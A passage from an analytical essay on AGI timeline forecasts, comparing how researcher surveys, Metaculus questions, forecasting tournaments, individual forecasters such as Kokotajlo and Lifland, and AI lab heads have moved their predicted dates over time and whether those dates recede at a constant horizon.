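Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by about nine years, and correcting everything else adds only one more year. Cotra's full model gave a later median than the first row because she expected growth in spending to slow. Davidson's version, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox reran it with Epoch's figures, he got 2030.

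The biological estimates that Yudkowsky attacked made much less difference. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days, hardly changes the result. He acknowledges this could be luck.

Alexander concludes that one bad input can ruin a good model. A reader of his review suggested, less charitably, that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The reader noted that Cotra had attributed her 2022 revision mostly to more thinking and conversation rather than to events in the world. Alexander replied that the AlexNet study was the only one of its kind available to her, and that its figure would have given too late a date even without her adjustment. The table supports his second point.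 But the adjustment did push the date later, and nobody can know what she would have done with a better study.

Yudkowsky's essay also contained a more useful criticism of the same input. He argued that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to reach professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He found this absurd. Unlike Platt's law, the example showed that a specific number, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, was too low, and a higher rate would move her forecast earlier.

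### An objection without a direction

If forecasters say thirty years out of habit, the true date could be 2030 or 2150. A reader who knew only that past forecasts had failed would probably have expected Cotra's date to be too early, as Moravec's was, but Yudkowsky expected it to be too late. The Open Philanthropy character asks how he can call an estimate worthless and also know which way it errs. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this, but replies that the biological method provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that his own view of AI progress separately implies earlier dates.

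Events since then have supported Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date more than his reasons for it. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and he expected researchers to find approaches that needed less computation. In a February 2026 review, Alexander found that the scaling trends had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He still thinks Yudkowsky had a sound argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would use the decades before 2050 to find something better. The argument omits the possibility that deep learning stalls and its replacement takes a century.

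By the time of the review, Alexander put the usual range of estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the new median. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Forecasts have continued to move earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her January predictions about software engineering "already feel much too conservative", about a month after making them. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

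These are changes of opinion, which could be wrong in either direction. Alexander observes that Crox's 2030 date "matches the current vibes", which was also true of Cotra's date in 2020. Crox, however, replaced a guess about algorithms with measured growth. But if transformative AI arrives in 2053, Cotra's original median will have been almost exactly right, even though her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low.

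## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Cotra, Moravec and most of the people in the public database chose to publish a date. Surveys also collect dates from researchers who would never have volunteered one, so they help show whether the predicted date recedes because researchers' opinions change or because of which predictions get published. If publication bias alone makes the date recede, the surveyed date should stay roughly the same from one survey to the next.

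Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published an early survey in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Most of the answers were split among twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Michie offered no option between twenty and fifty, so his survey can't show whether thirty years was already a popular estimate.

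If the three groups were about equal in size, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. A respondent who gave that answer may have had any figure from about 35 years upwards in mind, because fifty was the nearest option. Even so, these answers were much less optimistic than the database's pre-1980 predictions, which all put AI less than thirty years away.

AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar groups of people and found a smaller gap. The dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later than those in the statements. So if people who make public statements typically predict AI in twenty years, the wider group probably expects it in closer to thirty.

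The dates predicted in surveys also moved later. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups, including the hundred most cited AI authors, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The most cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance, about 37 years ahead. That is 28 years later than the 2022 date from Michie's survey, which was taken about 41 years earlier, so the drift rate is 0.7. The rate is 0.9 if the end point is instead the 2061 date that AI Impacts and its collaborators obtained in 2016. With that same end point, the rate is 1.2 if Michie's respondents really meant 35 years.

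These rates are rough because they compare different people who answered different questions. They suggest that researchers' private opinions followed something like the constant-horizon pattern until about 2016, with a horizon of around forty or fifty years. Publicity may explain why the horizon in the folklore is twenty years, but not why the predicted date kept moving. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the subject and saw the same movement. Most of the combined dates lay between 2035 and 2050, but in surveys from 2016 onwards most lay between 2040 and 2070.

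### Four rounds of the same question

A better series began in 2016. AI Impacts and its collaborators have since put nearly the same questions to researchers four times, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in later rounds, in a leading journal. Respondents always forecast high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that no major disruption delays science.

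Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combine the survey answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The 50% year is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's answer.

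The first three rows of the table use their figures. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Every row uses the same definition.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year | Horizon | Drift rate since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
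| May–June 2016 | 352, from two venues | 2061 | 45 years | |
| Summer 2022 | 738, from two venues | 2060 | 38 years | −0.2 |
| October 2023 | 2,778, from six venues | 2047 | 24 years | −11 |
| December 2024 | 1,580, from six venues | 2042 | 18 years | −4 |

The horizons are differences between calendar years. Counted from December 2024, the last one is closer to 17.

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Small technical choices can change it by at least that much. AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, and the figure became 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 instead of 2061 when they combined the 2016 answers by a different method. If the horizon had stayed constant at 45 years, the 2022 respondents would have said 2067.

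The date then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, and five years earlier in the next fourteen. With a constant horizon, the forecast at the end of 2024 would have been 2069, but respondents gave 2042, 27 years earlier. If researchers had kept to 2061, the date would still have been 37 years away.

The last two horizons, 24 and 18 years, both fall in the band of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala reported. But earlier horizons were longer and the horizon was still shrinking quickly, so these two surveys alone don't confirm that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. If researchers keep predicting 2042, the horizon will drop below 15 years after 2027. A survey at the end of 2027 would give 2045 if the horizon stayed at 18 years, 2042 if the predicted date stayed fixed, and an earlier year if the predicted date continued to shift.

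The delay in publication can also make a forecast seem to recede when no one has changed it. By September 2026, the forecast date of 2042 was sixteen years away, so a reader who took "eighteen years" from the news and counted forward would arrive at 2044.

### How much was a change of mind

The 2022 respondents were slightly more optimistic about high-level machine intelligence than the passage of time alone would have made them, although their 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 given in 2016. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years. Spread evenly, that puts about 7% in the period before the 2022 survey. Once those years had passed without it, the chance of its arriving by 2061 should have fallen from 50% to about 46%, and the 50% date should have moved a few years later.

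They may also have known the earlier result. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Researchers who remembered its result could have given a similar date, which would make the predicted date look more settled than it was.

Elapsed time matters much less for the drop in 2023. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029, so it assigned less than 2% to the fourteen months before the next survey. Waiting alone should have moved the forecast date about a year later, but it moved thirteen years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched during those months, and researchers' views of AI had clearly changed.

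Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed less than their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. Thirty-two questions about single milestones, such as folding laundry, appeared in both surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Most of these milestones were less than ten years away, so their dates could not move as far. Even so, if the expected date of a milestone ten years away moved one year earlier over the fourteen months between surveys, its horizon would shrink by about 22%, compared with 37% for high-level machine intelligence.

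In the previous decade, by contrast, the forecast for one milestone moved a lot while the overall date barely changed. Respondents in 2016 expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but a little over three years later, Zhang and colleagues' respondents expected it by 2034. If researchers worked out the overall date from the milestones, the two should move together. The mismatch supports Muehlhauser's suspicion that people rarely derive their overall date from the reasons they give for it.

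### The same people asked twice

All of these comparisons are between largely different groups of people. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the 352 researchers who had answered in 2016 the same question again about three and a third years later. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave usable answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues believed this was the first time anyone had recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress.

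The combined 50% year for these 49 people went from 2062 to 2076. Their horizon grew from 46 to 57 years, and the drift rate was about 4. A forecaster who has no idea of the yearly chance and sees nothing happen should have a drift rate of 2. If the shift was real, this group had become more pessimistic than the absence of the event alone could justify.

The difference may not have been real, since it was not statistically significant, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the small sample. With 49 people, the result is compatible with either a fixed date or a constant horizon. It does provide some evidence against the idea that individuals keep their predicted dates and all the drift comes from newcomers with later ones.

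Only 14% of the people who replied had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so this helps explain why the group's dates were rather late. It doesn't explain why they got later, since the same people answered both times.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample in 2019, which gave a date of 2060. The 2016 survey gave 2058 by the same method, so the drift rate is about 0.6. But the new sample was asked about most economically relevant tasks instead of every task, an easier target that should come sooner. If the new respondents had answered the old question, their date might well have been later than 2060, and the drift rate closer to that of the 49.

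Both measurements predate the sharp drop of 2023, so they don't show how far individual researchers revised their dates after ChatGPT. A standing panel, such as the one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is better suited to measuring this.

### Every task, or every job

AI Impacts asks some respondents about jobs instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" means that for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast dates for tasks and jobs have been more than fifty years apart in every round, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

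| Survey | Every task, 50% year | Every job, 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect humanity to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. They probably hadn't compared the two answers. AI Impacts gives each respondent only some of the questions.

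Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before the question about all jobs, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon or an electrician may make automating every job seem harder. Some respondents may also think of physical work only when they read about jobs, or may predict when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

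The verdict on the constant-horizon pattern even depends on which question is used. In 2016 respondents put the automation of all jobs about 120 years away, and in 2022 they put it 142 years away. The predicted date therefore receded by more than four years per year, while the date for all tasks stayed the same in those surveys.

Since 2022 the answers to the two questions have moved in the same direction, and by surprisingly similar proportions when measured as horizons instead of dates. Between 2022 and 2023 the horizon shrank by 37% for tasks and 35% for jobs. By December 2024 it had shrunk by a further 25% for tasks and about 20% for jobs. The answers aren't a reliable guide to whether full automation is two decades or seven away, but both versions of the question show much the same shift in expectations.

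### A question that doubles the answer

Apart from the definition, the form of the question also affects the predicted dates. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years the chance will be 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the probabilities at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now. Respondents who are asked for probabilities reliably give later dates than those who are asked for years.

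In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed two groups from the same population in the same month, assigning the question's wording at random. The first group put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The shorter estimate fits the saying that AI is always about twenty years off, and the longer one fits Platt's law. A single survey result near either number is therefore very poor evidence for a rule about forecasters.

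Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate answer, so AI Impacts weights them equally. Combining them this way makes the resulting date somewhat arbitrary, but it can't explain the drop. Even the more pessimistic wording gave 34 years, which is less than the combined figure of 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for 2022.

### Who answers

About 20% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues approached for their new sample replied. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% for its December 2024 survey. In the latter, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, also gives a rate of about one in ten.

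Low response rates have drawn criticism, mostly over the survey's questions about human extinction. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In an online discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano estimated that the true share would be around 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose half of the respondents expect AI early, and researchers with that view are three times as likely as others to answer the survey. Then only a quarter of all researchers hold it, and the published date is too early. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

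A bias equally strong in every round would make all the dates too early but would have little effect on the drift rate. It could have produced the thirteen-year drop only if it had grown suddenly between 2022 and 2023. The five-year drop in the last round is easier to doubt, because the response rate fell by a third at the same time.

In 2023 AI Impacts also added four venues to the original two in its sample, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinions. The mix of countries could matter more. In 2023 respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so removing them from the sample would move the 2047 date later by less than 11 years, still before 2060.

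Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. If these researchers expect AI sooner than academics do, each survey has missed more of the earliest forecasts than the one before. The date that researchers as a whole expect would then have moved closer even faster than the table shows.

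A small poll from October 2026 gives a much nearer date, though it is weak evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Of these, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years, which puts the median about three years away. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far less than doing every task better and more cheaply. Because about a fifth of respondents said AGI already exists, anyone repeating the question to measure drift will first need a definition that researchers agree no system has met.

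## Prediction platforms and forecasters who publish their medians

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, has run two questions about AGI since 2020, with written criteria that keep the definition fixed. It combines the answers into a community median that visitors can read on any day. The people who answer can change, so a shift in the median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The best evidence of whether individuals changed their minds comes from a few forecasters who have repeatedly published their own medians.

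### Two questions on Metaculus

The easier question is when a "weakly general AI" will exist. A single system must pass the kind of chat test once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, and resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy. It must also beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

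The harder question is about the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must withstand two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it as an AI, score highly in many academic subjects, solve interview-level programming problems, and control a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system that could automate most office work might still fail the robotics requirement, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

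Sarma and colleagues say the forecasts on these questions moved from about fifty years away to about five. If the fifty years refer to 2020, the date came closer by roughly eight years for each year that passed. That figure combines the two questions. The table separates them, using October 2022 figures from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), two dates for the harder question from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Metaculus's medians for August 2025 and July 2026.

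| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| About January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In the eleven months to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, to 2028. That is a drift rate of about 1.5, and the horizon grew from 20 months to 25. But forecasters had also predicted 2028 in October 2022, so the drift rate over nearly four years is about 0.

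Over the same eleven months, the median for the harder question moved later, to November 2033, and then back by more than a year. Comparing only the start and end of that period gives a drift rate of about 0.3, which looks almost like a fixed date. Since October 2022, the median has moved about two years earlier per calendar year, with most of the change before 2025.

Oddly, the date for the easier question receded in 2026 while the date for the harder one came closer. One possible reason is that several of the easier question's requirements no longer look difficult, and the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will run the right tests on one system. The Loebner contest has ended, and no laboratory has much to gain from training a new model on an Atari game from 1984. If the chance that somebody runs the tests is about the same every month, the expected date should recede by a month each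 month. In that case, the recent drift is weak evidence about expected AI progress.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups

The Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-run questions. One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive. The criteria were a two-hour Turing test, broad knowledge, interview-level programming and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with no robotics requirement. Hadshar places them between Metaculus's two sets of criteria.

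The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both were later than 2040, Metaculus's forecast at the time for its harder target. The superforecasters' 90% range, 2035 to 2120, did not include Metaculus's date for weakly general AI.

The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Their answers conflicted even within that survey. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, or by the end of 2072.

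The institute could not wait until 2060 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages careful thought but also agreement. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

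In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed a newer panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition of AGI was strict, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100 makes the experts' median dates earlier than ordinary medians. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, the unconditional median is the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, which is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The expert date comparable with a Metaculus median is therefore somewhat later than 2050.

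Taken at face value, the experts' date moved from 2046 to 2050 in three and a half years, a drift rate of 1.1, while the superforecasters' date moved from 2060 to 2047, a rate of −3.7. The experts' rate is close to that of a constant horizon, but their two dates are not directly comparable, because the panel had a much harder target than "advanced AI" and different people answered. The superforecasters' shift is more likely to reflect a real change in expectations, since they gave an earlier date for the harder target, although the assumption about 2100 accounts for some of the shift.

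### Two personal records

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left the most detailed record of their past forecasts. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works, and both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superhuman. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects their past median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.

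| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| By July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

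The oldest entries are the least reliable. Kokotajlo gave only a 30% and then a 40% chance by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimated the medians of 2070 and 2050. His November 2020 entry is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland kept a constant horizon. If dates given only as a year are taken as the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's drift rate was about −17 from 2018 to November 2020 and −1.4 over the next two years. It was 0 from December 2022 to January 2025, then 3.5 over the following year. Lifland's was −7.6 from 2021 to April 2025 and 4.7 from then until January 2026.

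Kokotajlo's changes to his forecast nearly cancel out between November 2020, when he said 2030, and January 2026, when he said December 2030. His drift rate over that period was about 0.1, and his horizon fell from nearly ten years to five. A critic who measured from January 2025 would accuse him of pushing the date back, but his forecast is forty years earlier than it was in 2018.

Two years without AGI should have moved Kokotajlo's median a little later, but it stayed at 2027. Either he saw enough progress to offset the wait, or his median moved later within 2027, for example from January to December, and the record gives only the year.

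### The most likely year and the median

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* authors had delayed their forecast. The authors had moved to later dates, but much of the coverage compared a modal year with a median. The modal year is the single year in which the event is most likely, and it can fall well before the median.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by year's end |
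|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42% | |

This forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 74% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. AGI forecasts tend to have this shape because the date can't be much earlier than today but could be much later, and the long tail pulls the median past the mode.

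In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, the median had slipped to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the original timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing the scenario would have been annoying.

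Comparing that mode of 2027 with his January 2026 median of December 2030 suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but comparing his medians gives two and a half. The AI Futures Project also found articles that credited Kokotajlo with results from Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default, and others that treated 2027 as a confident prediction. The group accepts some blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. The newspapers were still right that his forecast had moved later. His median moved two and a half years in nine months, a drift rate above 3, and he said in November 2025 that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

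### Other forecasters turned at the same times

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who had published at least two. The chart, in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, also includes the Metaculus community, researchers such as Cotra, and two laboratory heads, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. It shows when they expected machines to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

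Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though a few, such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's, did not. During 2025 the dates moved later for Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved to an earlier date.

The chart is a rough guide. Its author rounded the forecasts to four points in time and included some people whose definitions were a loose fit. People who looked at the news in early 2026 and kept their date don't count as having "updated". The forecasters also aren't independent, since they read each other's work and Metaculus users read all of them. Still, the chart follows individuals, so newcomers with different opinions can't have caused the changes in direction. It also contradicts the constant-horizon pattern, because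 the dates moved both earlier and later.

### The dates come closer again in 2026

The April 2026 update that moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding to mid-2028 also moved Lifland's, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that beats top experts moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project. The shift took about three months, a drift rate of roughly −6. In August the AI Futures Project reported "slightly shorter" timelines after adding two inputs to its model: how much AI speeds up its developers' work, and how much revenue AI companies earn.

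The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland's forecast therefore moved about three years earlier in about three months, a drift rate of about −12.

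The authors also gave AI that beats top experts a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. At the upper end of that range, the median falls in 2027, the year Kokotajlo gave as his median from 2022 to early 2025. All of these forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The main cause was a report by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

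They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Projecting the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Running their existing model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027. These dates agree reasonably well, but several depend on the METR estimate and others on figures from Anthropic, so an error in the underlying data would shift many of them together.

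METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2-fold, the figure one of the authors' calculations assumes for the previous May. Outsiders can't narrow the range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

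In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asks why it took METR to convince people. He thinks forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

### Whether the moves followed evidence

If a forecaster has used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next revision. FutureSearch raises this principle, then admits that it feels it knows which way its own forecast will move next.

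Kokotajlo's record suggests that his revisions were somewhat predictable. His date moved earlier four times up to December 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times during 2026. The direction changed only twice in eleven moves. If a coin toss had decided each direction, the probability of two or fewer changes would have been about 5%. The test is crude, because someone who announces one change of mind in several steps will produce a run of moves in the same direction, and the date should also move somewhat later as time passes. But the runs are consistent with Zvi's complaint that forecasters respond too slowly.

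Readers can check Lifland's reasons in his notes. In 2022 he moved his forecast ten years earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In December 2024 he cited surprisingly good scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering. In July 2025 he moved his forecast later, citing corrections to the team's model and "downlift", the finding that AI tools can slow programmers down.

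He says he doesn't remember exactly why his median dropped from 2050 to 2038, though GPT-4 probably contributed, or why it then dropped to 2035, though he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Those two changes account for 15 of the 29 years by which his forecast moved earlier between 2021 and April 2025. He had previously discounted short timelines because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them, but his own timelines shortened partly because he spent time with such people.

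Much of the delay in 2025 came from changes to the forecasting method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had, mainly because the authors had improved how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the April model had left out the fact that improvements get harder to find, so AI companies may need a lot of AI help just to keep up their old pace. This was as true in April as in December, so the later date came from correcting a mistake and did not mean that AI had slowed down.

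Events also gave forecasters reasons to predict later dates. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised hopes in late 2024. Developers trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people expected the skill to carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two thirds of the improvement also seems to have come from letting the models reason for longer, which is too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate.

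Yet the overall trend in capabilities barely changed. 80,000 Hours notes that an index compiled by Epoch put GPT-5 and other 2025 models right on the faster trend that had begun in 2024. During 2025, Metaculus's date for the harder question moved more than two years further into the future. The main change was in forecasters' opinion of whether the trend would last.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote down expectations specific enough to be proven wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he moved his timeline later because the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 hadn't happened. He doubted that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029.

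In 2026 Greenblatt revised his forecast in the opposite direction and said what he had gotten wrong. He had expected that, when results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the actual ratio at about twenty. He made both revisions because a stated expectation had turned out wrong, which is much better evidence of learning than a new date with no explanation.

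### Checking the pace of *AI 2027*

The scenario offers another check because it predicts intermediate events. Its authors graded their own predictions and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the prediction. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are only loosely related to what AI can do in practice.

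At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in mid-2027 (a little over two years after publication) would come after about three years and five months, around September 2028. That supports the authors' decision in 2025 to push their forecasts later, but not as late as Kokotajlo's December 2030. He needed the low uplift score or the new model to justify that date.

Both of the weaker scores have since improved. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied to the blog that revenue had overtaken the prediction. Lifland and colleagues now read METR's report as putting uplift five months ahead of the scenario. A jump from 17% of the predicted level to five months ahead would be an extraordinary acceleration, but the first estimate may have been too low or METR's may be too high. The redactions make this difficult to judge.

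Data from other companies point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real internal tasks AI completes at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's tests would predict, and that the gap widened every month. Greenblatt had earlier estimated that METR's tests and ordinary company tasks differed by a factor of only two or three, with no sign of rapid growth. Naam's newer figures cast doubt on whether that gap has stayed small. They don't directly contradict METR's report, because they include little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail.

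None of the median dates for AGI in these personal records has arrived yet, not even the 2027 median Kokotajlo gave in December 2022. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be only one miss on a forecast that gave even odds. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a separate test only if companies don't deliberately slow down first.

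## What heads of AI laboratories have said, year by year

The heads of the large AI laboratories see new systems before independent forecasters like Kokotajlo and Lifland do, but they have a commercial reason to predict early dates. Their forecasts are harder to compare than published medians because most come from interviews and social media posts. One speaker says AI "could" reach some level of capability in a few years, another says it will "for sure", and they seldom mean the same level.

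The table covers five people. Elon Musk founded xAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. The drift rate compares each statement with the same person's previous one. It uses the midpoint of any range and ignores differences between targets, so it is only approximate.

| Who and when | What would arrive | Strength of claim | Arrival date | Horizon (years) | Drift rate |
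|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | "I think" | By 2025 | Under 5 | |
| Musk, mid-2022 | AGI | Most likely | By 2029 | 7 | 2 |
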